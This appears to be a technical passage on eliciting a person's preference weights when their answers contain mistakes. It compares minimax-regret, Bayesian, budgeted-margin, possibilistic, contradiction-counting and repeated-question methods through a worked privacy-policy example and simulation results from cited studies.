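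A series of ten questions has room for only one or two repeats, and a single match is weak evidence of how reliable someone is. A person who makes random errors on 5% of answers will answer a repeated question the same way 90.5% of the time, and someone who makes them on 25% will do so 62.5% of the time.

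## What does a wrong answer do to a method that stops early?

Incremental elicitation rarely repeats a question and treats every answer as a fact about the person's weights. One wrong answer can therefore permanently rule out the true weights, and the system may then report that it has found the best option when it has not. How much worse off this leaves the person depends mostly on which question they got wrong.

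### A false guarantee

For the person with a privacy weight of 0.9, P1 to P4 score 5.4, 9, 7.6 and 7. The first question asks them to choose between P4 and P2, and they prefer P2. If they misread the question and pick P4, the system infers that w is at most 0.7 and recommends P1, as it did when the person with w = 0.6 gave the same answer.

The next question compares P1 with P4. This time the person answers correctly and picks P4, which puts w between 0.5 and 0.7. As before, that range settles the choice on P4, so the system stops.

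| After | Range of w | Recommendation | Reported max regret | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No answers | 0 to 1 | P4 | 3 | 2 |
| P4 over P2 (wrong) | 0 to 0.7 | P1 | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| P4 over P1 (correct) | 0.5 to 0.7 | P4 | 0 | 2 |

The person ends up with a policy worth 7 to them, although P2 is worth 9. The system would have recommended the same policy without asking any questions, but it would have warned that the person might lose up to 3 points. With a tolerance of 1, it would have stopped after the wrong answer and adopted P1, the worst of the four policies for this person.

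A regret of zero normally guarantees that the chosen option is the best one, as Benabbou and colleagues note, but it no longer does if a wrong answer has excluded the person's real weight.

### Why correct answers do not repair the damage

Answers can only remove weights from the consistent set, so after the mistake the system can get no closer to 0.9 than 0.7, however many correct answers follow. Adam and Destercke call their version of this problem "A single error to ruin everything". In their example, the same person wrongly picks P3 over P2, which limits w to 2/3 or less.

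Contradictory answers would show that something was wrong, but an efficient method rarely gets them. It skips questions that earlier answers already seem to settle, and only those questions can expose a mistake.

After the mistake in the example, the system could ask about five other pairs of policies. This person's correct answers to four of them are compatible with a w of at most 0.7. Only the comparison of P3 with P4 would reveal the problem, because picking P3 implies that w is at least 0.75. But the system has no reason to ask about P3, which is not the best policy at any weight.

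If the system stores the answers for later menus, it also stores the mistake. If P2 became unavailable, the system would choose P4 over P3 without asking, although P3 is 0.6 points better for this person.

Methods that aim for accurate weights have the same weakness. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that their heart-transplant algorithm deletes outcomes safely, but the proof assumes that the true weights have not been ruled out. After a seriously wrong answer, the algorithm could delete the person's favourite outcome without showing it to them.

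Adam and Destercke tested the effect of wrong answers in 200 simulations with 30 options, each rated from 0 to 1 on four criteria. The simulated people answered at random 30% of the time, which makes about 15% of answers wrong. After at most 15 questions, the ordinary method chose options that were on average 0.105 worse than the best, or about one point on the scale used for the policies. The regret it calculated fell throughout, even though the real loss sometimes rose. Versions that treated answers as less than certain had losses of 0.043 to 0.081, but they also stopped as soon as they detected an inconsistency, which may explain part of the difference.

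### How often will a short series contain a mistake?

If a person answers each of n questions wrongly with probability e, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

| Error rate | 2 questions | 10 questions | 40 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 10% | 33% |
| 5% | 10% | 40% | 87% |
| 10% | 19% | 65% | 98.5% |

An error rate of 10% is realistic for hard questions, since people in the kidney studies went against their own usual choice about that often. At that rate, almost nobody would answer 40 questions without a mistake, so a guarantee that requires every answer to be correct would rarely hold. Asking more questions makes such a guarantee less likely to hold, even if it improves the estimate of the weights.

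However, errors may not be independent. Suppose half of all people never make mistakes and the other half make them 20% of the time. The average error rate is still 10%, but 45% of people make at least one mistake in 10 questions, and 50% do in 40. The guarantee then holds for about half of the people, but the system cannot easily identify them.

### Good questions are often hard

The calculation above gives every question the same error rate, but questions tend to get harder as a system learns. Suppose the system halves the range of w each time, using pairs like P2 and P4, whose utility gap changes by 10 points as w goes from 0 to 1. On the first question, the gap can be as large as 5 points. By the fourth, the range of w is 0.125 wide and the gap is at most 0.625 points. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a person's chance of answering wrongly can be below 1% on the first question but is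 at least 35% on the fourth.

Later mistakes affect the estimate less. A wrong answer to the fourth question leaves the true w at most 0.0625 outside the remaining range, while a wrong answer to the first can leave it up to 0.5 outside. This makes it more worrying that several surveys found people's first answers to be their least reliable.

Some questions are also hard because there are strong reasons on both sides. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) looked for signs of indecision in interviews with 20 people, who each talked through three choices between kidney patients. These signs included hedging, going back and forth, and discomfort with choosing. Eighteen people showed at least one sign, and eight did so on two or more choices.

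How a system selects questions affects how hard they are. *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (2020) compared questions that maximise regret with questions that maximise information, using simulated users who chose between paths. In one experiment, users had an average 96% chance of answering the regret-based questions correctly, against 92% for the information-based ones. If every question had the average chance for its method, ten questions would produce at least one mistake 34% of the time with the regret-based method and 57% with the information-based one. Regret-based questions tend to be easier because the method selects pairs where the wrong choice would be much worse, and those options usually differ clearly in utility.

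### When does a mistake cost little?

A wrong answer can exclude the true weights without changing the recommendation. Suppose someone with w = 0.6 wrongly picks P2 over P3, which implies that w is at least 2/3. They then correctly pick P4 over P2, so w seems to lie between 2/3 and 0.7. The true value is outside this range, but P4 is the best policy both inside it and at 0.6.

Such luck is less likely with the current solution strategy, which compares the recommendation with its worst rival, because it asks so few questions. It would ask the same person only to compare P4 with P2, then P4 with P1. A mistake on the first question would change the final choice to P2, which scores 1 point lower than P4, and a mistake on the second would change it to P1, which scores 0.4 lower.

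The next table shows what happens when different people get the first question wrong and answer the rest correctly. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the chance of a mistake.

| Privacy weight | Gap between P4 and P2 | Chance of a mistake | Loss after a mistake | Chance × loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 | 0.2% | 7.6 | 0.02 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 5% | 3.4 | 0.16 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 27% | 1 | 0.27 |
| 0.72 | 0.2 | 45% | 0.2 | 0.09 |
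| 0.9 | 2 | 12% | 2 | 0.24 |

The expected loss from mistakes is greatest when the gap between the options is moderate. People often make mistakes on near ties but lose little by them on the current menu, and they rarely make mistakes on easy questions, where the loss would be large. For a choice between a person's two best options with a gap of g points, the expected loss is g / (1 + e^g), which peaks at about 0.28 points when g is about 1.3.

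Slips don't follow this pattern, because a person can press the wrong button on an easy question too. If the person with w = 0.1 slipped on 1% of questions, their expected loss on this question would be about 0.08 points, four times the figure in the table.

The heart-transplant study offers some evidence that people err mostly when two outcomes are close in value. In about two-thirds of the clear choices that the learned weights failed to predict, the weights gave the rejected outcome a higher utility than the chosen one, but by no more than a tenth of the utility of the person's favourite outcome. However, many randomly chosen pairs may be that close.

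Near ties can also be dangerous when the two options are almost the same. Suppose the system asks the person with w = 0.9 to compare P4, rated 7 and 7, with a hypothetical policy rated 7.1 on privacy and 6.9 on convenience. The new policy is only 0.08 points better for them, so they have a 48% chance of picking P4. That answer would imply that w is at most 0.5. The system would then adopt P1 with a reported regret of zero, and the person would lose 3.6 points. A designer therefore needs to check how many weights each answer would exclude, as well as how close the two options are, before treating a close call as harmless.

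### Do chosen questions still beat random ones?

A wrong answer also affects which questions the system asks next. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) tested whether choosing questions based on earlier answers still helps when people's answers break the usual assumptions. The researchers simulated 50 people in each setting and asked each between 5 and 50 questions. Options had 3 to 15 features, usually rated from 1 to 10. In most settings, each person had a random weight between −1 and 1 for every feature, so a feature could count against an option.

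The researchers compared three ways of selecting questions:

- The random method drew pairs without regard to earlier answers.
- The closest-call method looked at 1,000 random pairs and picked the one whose options scored most nearly the same under its current weights.
- The Bayesian method also looked at 1,000 pairs, but picked the one with the largest expected information gain.

All three methods then fitted linear weights to the answers in the same way. Accuracy was the share of 1,000 new comparisons that the fitted weights predicted correctly. When people had stable linear preferences and made no errors, both active methods beat random questions in every case.

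| Problem with the answers | Bayesian method against random | Closest-call method against random |
|---|---|---|
| Response noise | Better, even with a lot of noise | Better with little noise, similar with a lot |
| Preference noise | Similar at almost every noise level | Similar at almost every noise level |
| Changed weights, 5 features | Often ahead again within 10 to 20 questions | Slower to recover |
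| Changed weights, 10 features, after question 20 or 30 | Often similar or worse up to question 50 | Often similar or worse up to question 50 |
| If-then rules instead of weights, few features | Similar or worse | Similar or worse |
| A few interactions between features | Better after 30 questions | Better after 30 questions |
| Many features missing from the model | Little advantage | Little advantage |

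These simulations did not include minimax regret or a stopping rule. The fitting method also allowed some answers to disagree with the weights, so no answer permanently excluded the true weights. The losses therefore came from less useful questions and a poorer fit. In a method that treats answers as hard constraints, a wrong answer could also permanently exclude the true weights.

The simulation added a random error to the utility gap each time a person answered. When the error had a standard deviation of 2, the Bayesian method was ahead of random questions after as few as 20 comparisons. For options with 5 to 10 features, an error of that size would reverse about one in ten answers to random questions. The closest-call method did worse, probably because it selects apparent ties, where noise reverses the most answers. The Bayesian method partly avoids this problem because near-random answers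 have little expected information gain.

With **preference noise**, the simulated person drew slightly different weights for every question. Neither active method did much better than random questions unless the noise was very small. This doesn't by itself show that shifting weights are a worse problem than random errors, because the two noise settings are not directly comparable. With ratings from 1 to 10, the same setting disturbs the utility gap between two random options about four times as much when it applies to the weights. There is still reason to expect preference noise to be harder to deal with, because a system can reduce the effect of response noise by comparing options that differ more, but this also magnifies the effect of any shift in the weights.

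Keswani and colleagues also tried noise that faded as people answered more questions. The fading helped the active methods considerably with response noise, but with preference noise they still had an advantage only when the noise was small.

In these simulations, each person's weights changed once, after 10, 20 or 30 questions. Some people narrowed their attention to one feature, some went from one feature to all of them, and some switched to entirely new weights. The active methods were ahead before the change, but afterwards they were still using old answers that no longer described the person and that had also shaped the questions. They had the most trouble recovering when there were ten features, the change came late and the weights were entirely new. When people narrowed their attention to four features instead of one, both active methods recovered and beat random questions in every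 setting tested.

**Misspecification.** Some simulated people followed if-then rules, such as favouring patients over 50 regardless of their exact age. Others let the importance of one feature depend on another, or used features the system could not see. The active methods generally gained less from choosing questions when a person's judgments were further from a weighted sum. With if-then rules and many features, the Bayesian method was slightly more accurate than asking random questions after 30 comparisons.

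A misspecified model can do harm even when every answer is sincere and consistent. Flanigan and Si describe someone who wants two people, A and B, to share two benefits almost equally, with slightly more for A. If the system asks about each benefit separately, this person leans towards A both times. A model that treats the cases as independent can fit these answers perfectly, but it gives A both benefits, which is almost the worst possible result for this person.

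### What later studies add

Flanigan and Si also simulated people who could not decide on some questions but had to answer anyway. Each decision involved five candidates with five features, and they tested 40 sets of weights. The system used a Bayesian method and stopped asking once its estimate had barely moved for five questions in a row. The table shows how much utility its choices lost, as a share of the range between the best and worst candidates.

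| How undecided people answered | Average loss | Loss on the worst possible decision |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Went by the most important feature that separated the options | 1.1% | 17% |
| Chose the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The average loss was small, but the error in the weights was between 14 and 24% of the largest possible error. That would be tolerable in a system that makes many routine choices, but not in one that might face a single unusual, high-stakes decision. The estimate could also stop moving and still be wrong. For example, when undecided people went by their most important feature, the system gave that feature too much weight in 38 of 40 runs.

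These results come from simulations, and real people's weights may change in milder or messier ways. In the later study of 404 people by Keswani and colleagues, those with steadier answers tended to narrow their attention over time, and a mild version of this narrowing did no lasting harm in the simulations. The fitted weights of the 153 least stable people shifted much more from session to session, but part of this could be response noise. The study used only random and repeated questions, so it can't show whether choosing questions would have helped or hurt with these people.

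The two direct tests with human answers gave different results. Chosen questions led to better recommendations in the hospital-bed trial, but gave no advantage when Zhou and Biyik used stored answers from several annotators. The trial is more relevant to learning one person's weights, because each recommendation used only that person's answers. But participants finished within minutes, with little time for their weights to change, so the trial did not test late changes in preference, which harmed active learning most in the 2024 simulations.

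## Which methods tolerate wrong answers, and at what cost?

In the privacy example, one wrong answer led the system to choose P4 and report zero regret, although P2 was 2 points better for the person. To avoid this, a system has to conclude less from each answer. It can leave a margin around each cut, treat weights that conflict with an answer as less probable instead of impossible, count contradictions, or ask again. Each of these methods requires extra questions, weakens the guarantee, or does both.

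### A margin around each cut

Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, wanted to help officials in Los Angeles choose a policy for allocating housing to homeless people. Their method keeps the linear cuts but allows each answer to be somewhat wrong. If the person prefers x to y in question k, the weights only have to satisfy

u(x) − u(y) ≥ −εₖ, where no εₖ is negative and ε₁ + … + ε_K ≤ Γ.

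Here εₖ is the amount of utility by which answer k may contradict the weights, and Γ limits the total across all K answers. A large εₖ for one answer leaves less for the others.

Suppose Γ is 2 points and the person with w = 0.9 wrongly picks P4 over P2. The system infers only that 7 − 10w is at least −2, so w is at most 0.9, which barely includes the true weight. The person then correctly picks P4 over P1. Without a margin, this answer would put w at 0.5 or more, but if all 2 points of Γ are applied to it, w could still be 0. The system recommends P4 and reports a max regret of 2, which is exactly what this person loses.

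This disadvantages people who answer correctly. Someone with w = 0.6 gives the same two answers and gets the same report, although P4 is the best policy for them. The system cannot tell the two people apart, so it has to warn both or neither.

To set the budget, Vayanos and colleagues suggest

Γ = 2σ√K × erf⁻¹(2p − 1),

where σ is the standard deviation of the error in judging one option, erf⁻¹ is the inverse of the error function, and p is the desired probability that the budget is large enough. For ten questions and p = 0.9, this gives 5.7σ. The formula treats the errors as a sum in which overestimates and underestimates partly cancel, whereas contradictions can only add up. That matters little over ten questions, but over a much longer series the contradictions could grow in proportion to K and exceed a budget that grows only with √K.

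The budget handles near ties better than slips. If someone with w = 0.1 presses the wrong button and picks P2 over P4, the answer contradicts their weights by 6 points, and a budget of 2 excludes the true weight. An earlier method by Bertsimas and O'Hair instead limits the number of wrong answers, whatever their size. This covers slips, but each answer rules out fewer weights. One of the two answers above implies that w is at most 0.7, and the other that it is at least 0.5. If either one may be wrong, they exclude nothing, because every w from 0 to 1 agrees with at least one.

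Vayanos and colleagues fix the number of questions in advance, typically at around ten, instead of using a stopping rule. They compared methods on simulated people, measuring guaranteed utility on a scale where 0 is the guarantee before any questions and 1 is the guarantee with full knowledge of the person's weights. After ten questions with their method, the lowest guarantee for any simulated person averaged 0.91 across datasets, compared with 0.54 for random questions, 0.40 for Bertsimas and O'Hair's method, and 0.50 for a Bayesian method by Sauré and Vielma. Most of the improvement came in the first five questions.

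The methods differed less in the quality of their recommendations. The margin method was ahead from the second question to the ninth, but after ten questions its recommended option ranked 4.3 on average in the person's true order of preference, compared with 4.0 for Sauré and Vielma's method. A designer who needs a guarantee has a clear reason to prefer the margin method, but one who only wants good recommendations on average does not.

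Vayanos and colleagues also rule out repeated questions, because a repeat brings no benefit in the worst case. In practice a repeat can be informative, because both answers draw on the same budget. If the person picks P4 over P2 a second time, the upper limit on w falls from 0.9 to 0.8. If the answers contradict one another by more than the budget allows, no weights remain possible. This is evidence that either the budget is too small or the utility model is wrong, but it doesn't show which.

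The hospital-bed trial used an algorithm of this kind, so the approach has had at least one test with real people.

### Probabilities instead of cuts

A Bayesian system keeps a probability distribution over the weights and updates it after every answer. Suppose it starts with a flat distribution, so that the probability that w is at least 0.7 is 0.30, and assumes that people answer wrongly 10% of the time. When the person picks P4 over P2, the probability that w is at least 0.7 becomes

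(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.045.

If the person later picks P2 over P4, the probability returns to 0.30, and picking P2 once more raises it to 0.79. Each answer multiplies or divides the odds by 9, so a later answer can undo an earlier one.

Bourdache, Perny and Spanjaard (2020), in *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization*, use such a distribution to choose questions and decide when to stop. They replace the largest possible loss with an average one. The pairwise expected regret of x against y is

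PER(x, y) = the average of max(0, u(y) − u(x)) over the distribution of weights.

The system picks its recommendation and its questions as in the current solution strategy, but uses this average instead of the worst case. It stops asking questions when the recommendation's max expected regret, meaning its expected regret against its strongest rival, falls below a threshold, such as a set percentage of its starting value.

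The table follows the person with w = 0.9, who gets the first question wrong and the rest right. It uses the simple 10% error rate. From the second question on, the system asks about its recommendation and the worst rival.

| Answer | Probability that w is at least 0.7 | Recommendation | Max expected regret | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.30 | P4 | 0.50 | 2 |
| P4 over P2 (wrong) | 0.045 | P1 | 0.17 | 3.6 |
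| P4 over P1 | 0.12 | P4 | 0.19 | 2 |
| P4 over P1 again | 0.14 | P4 | 0.21 | 2 |
| P2 over P4 | 0.59 | P2 | 0.45 | 0 |
| P2 over P4 again | 0.93 | P2 | 0.08 | 0 |

After the first two answers, the standard method calculates a regret of zero and stops. The Bayesian system's expected regret is still 0.19, so with a threshold of 0.1 it continues until it has found the right policy. Under the same rule, someone with w = 0.6 who makes no mistakes would answer four questions instead of two.

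The table also shows which guarantees the system loses. Expected regret can rise after an answer, unlike minimax regret, which provably never rises. Expected regret is also an average over everyone who might have given the same answers, so it does not limit how much one person can lose. With a threshold of 0.2, the system would have stopped after the first answer and adopted P1, and this person would have lost 3.6 points.

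Bourdache and colleagues tested their Bayesian method on 50 random problems that each required choosing a set of items from 100 to serve five objectives. When 24% of answers were wrong, its final recommendations achieved at least 96% of the best possible utility on average. A method that treated every answer as certain stopped sooner, but never exceeded 94% and reached at most 90% on three-quarters of the problems. The test favoured the Bayesian method because the simulated errors followed the noise formula built into its updates. The simulated people were also unusual in caring about only one objective each.

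The updates assume that errors are independent given the weights, so a mistake on one answer doesn't make a mistake on another more likely. This assumption is least plausible for repeated questions, and the system in the table repeats two. Someone who misread a policy the first time may misread it again, and someone who remembers their first answer may stick to it. If the person wrongly picked P4 over P2 three times, the system would lower the probability that w is at least 0.7 to 0.0006. If they were only repeating their first answer, the probability should have stayed at 0.045, its value after that answer.

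### Grades of possibility

Adam and Destercke object that a Bayesian system cannot detect when the answers are inconsistent. After every update it rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, which hides how badly all the weights fit the answers. A designer could check the total before rescaling, which is 0.021 for the five answers in the table. A person tossing a coin would produce the same five answers with probability 0.031. The lower total is a reason to suspect the model, although five answers are too few to show that it is wrong.

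Their own method gives each set of weights a possibility between 0 and 1, and these values need not sum to 1. The person or the designer sets a confidence α for each answer. Weights that agree with the answer get a possibility of 1, and those that disagree get 1 − α. The system can combine several answers by multiplying their possibilities. Setting α to 1 gives the ordinary cut, which rules out all weights that disagree with the answer. An answer with α = 0 has no effect.

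The inconsistency of the answers is

K = 1 − the highest possibility of any weight vector.

K is zero if at least one weight vector agrees with every answer. Otherwise, it measures how strongly the answers conflict. This K is unrelated to the number of questions in the budget formula.

Regret becomes an average over levels of possibility. Suppose α is 0.7 and the person with w = 0.9 wrongly picks P4 over P2. Weights up to 0.7 keep a possibility of 1, and higher ones fall to 0.3. P1's max regret is 0.8 over the fully possible weights and 5 over all of them, so its graded regret is

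0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.06.

The system recommends P1, as the standard method does, but reports a regret of 2.06 instead of 0.8. It also asks a different next question, comparing P1 with P2, because the downgraded weights still count. The person correctly picks P2, which makes P4 the new recommendation and P2 its worst rival. They then pick P2 over P4. No weight now agrees with all three answers except w = 0.7, where P2 and P4 tie. Excluding that weight, the highest possibility is 0.3, so K is 0.7, which reveals the mistake.

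The system stops asking questions when K exceeds a limit, graded regret falls below a threshold, or it has asked the maximum number of questions. Adam and Destercke prove that graded regret never rises while the answers remain consistent, and that it is never lower than the ordinary minimax regret after the same answers. But neither result protects against a mistake that has not yet caused a contradiction. In the example, the person would have lost 3.6 points when the system reported 2.06.

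In the simulations with 30% random answers, a confidence of 0.7 gave a mean real regret of 0.044 (95% confidence interval: 0.030 to 0.058), compared with 0.105 (0.082 to 0.127) for the standard method. The graded versions stopped at the first contradiction, sometimes as early as the third question, so this result shows that stopping there limits the harm from wrong answers. It does not show that the method can recover from a mistake and go on to find the best option. The researchers leave the repair of contradictory answers to future work.

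The choice of α also affects regret. At 0.9, mean regret was 0.081, and its confidence interval overlaps with the standard method's. Confidences of 0.5 and 0.7 did better, even though about 85% of all answers were correct, so a designer can't assume that the best α is the share of answers expected to be correct.

Adam and Destercke also simulated people who did not use a weighted sum of the values. Inconsistency rose quickly for people who put most of the weight on an option's worst rating, and for people who answered entirely at random. It rose more slowly when the true rule was close to a weighted sum, but then the wrong model probably does less harm. K cannot distinguish careless answers from a wrong model, because a careless person who uses a weighted sum can have the same K as a careful person who doesn't.

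### Counting contradictions

A simpler method counts how many answers each weight vector gets wrong. Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models*, start with several thousand random weight vectors. After each answer, they add one mistake to the total of every vector that predicted the opposite. A vector is plausible if its total is within κ of the lowest total, with κ = 2 in their experiments. The system stops asking questions when every plausible vector has the same best option.

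The system therefore drops a vector only if it has at least three more mistakes than the best one. In the privacy example, someone with w = 0.6 who makes no mistakes answers six questions instead of two, because the system must rule out P1 and P2 three times each.

Escamocher and colleagues compared this method with two others in simulations with 1,000 options and a 10% chance of error on each question. Each cell gives the average number of questions asked and how often the system found the best option.

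| Criteria | Minimax regret | Bayesian | Counting contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.6 questions, 60% | 12.1 questions, 97% | 10.7 questions, 100% |
| 4 | 7.8 questions, 34% | 17.9 questions, 99% | 22.2 questions, 100% |
| 5 | 11.9 questions, 34% | 26.5 questions, 97% | 30.4 questions, 97% |
| 6 | 16.7 questions, 28% | 35.9 questions, 100% | 35.9 questions, 100% |

Methods that tolerate errors needed roughly two or three times as many questions, but they were much more accurate. The table overstates the practical harm of using minimax regret, because it counts choosing the second-best of 1,000 options as a failure, even though that option may be almost as good as the best.

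The Bayesian method found the best option about as often as counting did, but it needed 3 to 6 seconds of computing per question, compared with 0.04 seconds for counting. A slower version of counting, which looks for questions that split the plausible vectors evenly, needed only 28.4 questions with six criteria and was right every time.

Counting doesn't require the designer to know the error rate. With four criteria and κ = 2, accuracy stayed at 100% up to an error rate of 15%, then fell to 94% at 20% and 88% at 25%. A larger κ would restore accuracy but require more questions. The researchers prove that the chance of a wrong recommendation approaches zero as κ grows, if every question's error rate is below some limit that is itself under 50%, and if one of the random vectors implies the same answers the person would give.

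The error rate may differ between questions. In one of their examples, it is 4% the first time a question comes up, 6% after one mistake on it and 7% after two. The proof covers this slight tendency to repeat mistakes, but not a person who always gives the same wrong answer. The assumption is also harder to meet when two options are nearly tied, because the error rate then approaches 50%.

### Asking again

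A system can also keep the ordinary cuts, ask each question several times and take the majority answer. The number of repeats depends on the error rate p. Each repeat adds 1 to the lead of the right answer with probability 1 − p and subtracts 1 with probability p. After n repeats the average lead is n(1 − 2p), while its standard deviation is

2√(np(1 − p)).

The lead grows in proportion to n, but the random variation grows only with √n, so n must grow roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − 2p)² to keep the lead at a fixed multiple of the variation.

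| Error rate | 1/(1 − 2p)² | Repeats for a majority that is right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 | 3 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 5 |
| 25% | 4 | 19 |
| 40% | 25 | about 130 |

Repeating every question takes more answers than a well-designed search. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) relates the number of questions in a search like the one for w to the capacity of a noisy communication channel. An answer with error rate p carries at most 1 − H(p) bits, where H is entropy. That is 0.53 bits at 10%, 0.19 at 25% and 0.03 at 40%. Four error-free answers halve the range of w four times and so supply 4 bits. At an error rate of 10%, a search would need about 7.5 answers to gain as much, while asking each of the four questions five times takes 20. A good search needs fewer answers because it moves on when an answer fits the current estimate of w, and returns to that part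 of the range only if later answers conflict. As p approaches 50%, the capacity shrinks in proportion to (1 − 2p)², so the number of questions grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2p)² even for the best search.

Close calls therefore take a very large number of answers to settle. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, 1 − 2p is about half the utility gap when the gap is small, so halving the gap quadruples the number of answers required. A system that only has to choose one option should usually skip such questions and repeat those where a wrong answer would exclude many weights.

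All these figures assume that a person's chance of making a mistake on a repeated question doesn't depend on their earlier answers. If half of someone's mistakes come from a persistent misunderstanding, repeats can remove only the other half. Showing the options in a different order, or asking about another pair that tests the same weights, would make a repeated mistake less likely.

### Asking easier questions

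A system can choose questions that people are less likely to answer wrongly, instead of correcting errors afterwards. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot learning how fast a person wants it to move when it picks up plates. If the person is equally likely to prefer any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second, the question that splits the range in half might compare 4.9 with 5.1. A correct answer would be very informative, but nobody can see the difference between those speeds.

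A popular rule called volume removal picks the question expected to eliminate the most weights. A pair of identical options provably scores as highly under this rule as any question can, even though the answer would reveal nothing about the weights. The rule works in practice only because the software that searches for the best question usually settles on a question whose options differ.

Bıyık and colleagues choose the question with the largest expected information gain, a measure that Zhou and Biyik later used for reward models. Questions whose options are nearly tied score badly on this measure. In simulations, choosing questions this way led to faster learning than volume removal. In a user study with simulated tasks and a real Fetch robot, people also reported that the questions were easier. Those reports are useful evidence about effort, but people may still give wrong answers to questions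 they find easy.

Their stopping rule sets a minimum information gain for each question, based on a burden such as the time it takes to answer, and ends the session when no question exceeds its minimum. In the privacy example with a flat distribution and a 10% error rate, asking the person to choose between P4 and P2 gains 0.46 bits. If they pick P4, asking the same question again would gain only 0.11 bits. If they pick P2, the less expected answer, a repeat would gain 0.36 bits. With a minimum of 0.2 bits per question, a repeat would therefore be worthwhile only after P2.

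The rule measures, in bits, how much the system learns about the weights, not how much the person stands to lose. The system could therefore ask about weights that don't affect the choice, or stop when the remaining uncertainty is small but could still lead to a serious mistake. Using expected regret instead avoids this weakness.

*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) tested the stopping rule with simulated users in four environments. It assigned a lower cost to questions whose two options differed mainly in one feature, since people may find those easier to interpret. The rule stopped the questions close to the point where total information gain minus total cost was highest. This shows that the rule achieves its own objective, but not that the robot behaved well afterwards or that real people would agree with the assumed costs.

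### Comparing the methods

| Method | Extra questions | Guarantee | Can it reveal a wrong utility model? | If the error rate is higher than assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin and budget | None with a fixed number, but regret may never reach zero | A worst-case limit, if the contradictions fit the budget | Only if no weights remain | It can exclude the true weights without warning |
| Bayesian | About two to three times as many in simulations | A limit on average loss, if the starting distribution and error model are right | Not without a separate check | It becomes too confident and stops too early |
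| Graded possibility | More as confidence falls | A worst-case limit, but only if the answers are correct | Yes, but it can't distinguish a wrong model from mistakes | It reports too little regret until a contradiction appears |
| Counting contradictions | About two to three times as many in simulations | A high chance of finding the best option, if κ is large enough | Not directly, though a high lowest total is a warning | Accuracy falls unless κ rises |
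| Repeated questions | Three to five times as many at error rates of 5 to 10% | The ordinary guarantee, with high probability | No, because a consistent person repeats the same answers | Majorities are wrong more often |
| Easier questions | Often fewer | None beyond that of the method used to update the weights | No | It still helps, but stops too early if it assumes too little noise |

These methods can be combined. A Bayesian system can use information gain to avoid near ties and expected regret to decide when to stop. The heart-transplant algorithm used a small margin around each cut along with other precautions.

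Every entry about the error rate assumes that the designer has to guess it, and a short session gives little chance to correct the guess. Suppose the true rate is 30% and a Bayesian system assumes 10%. After the first answer in the example, the system calculates a probability of 0.045 that w is at least 0.7, when the correct figure is 0.16. A cautious designer could assume 30% for everyone, but each answer would then change the odds by a factor of only 2.3 instead of 9, and careful people would have to answer many more questions.

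If the error rate rises during the session, a system that assumes a constant rate gives late answers too much weight. A Bayesian system can correct for this by assuming a higher rate for each later question. A margin method could reserve more of its budget for the end, and the possibilistic method could lower α. However, several surveys found that the first answer was the least reliable, and in that case a system that discounts late answers would give the first one too much weight.

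None of these adjustments helps when a tired person starts to judge by privacy alone and so picks P2 over P4 every time. Each repeat of the question would make the Bayesian system more certain that w is high, and the others would also come to favour high values. The only sign of the change would be a conflict with the person's answers from before they tired, and once the later answers outnumbered those, a system that assumes random errors would treat the earlier ones as the mistakes.
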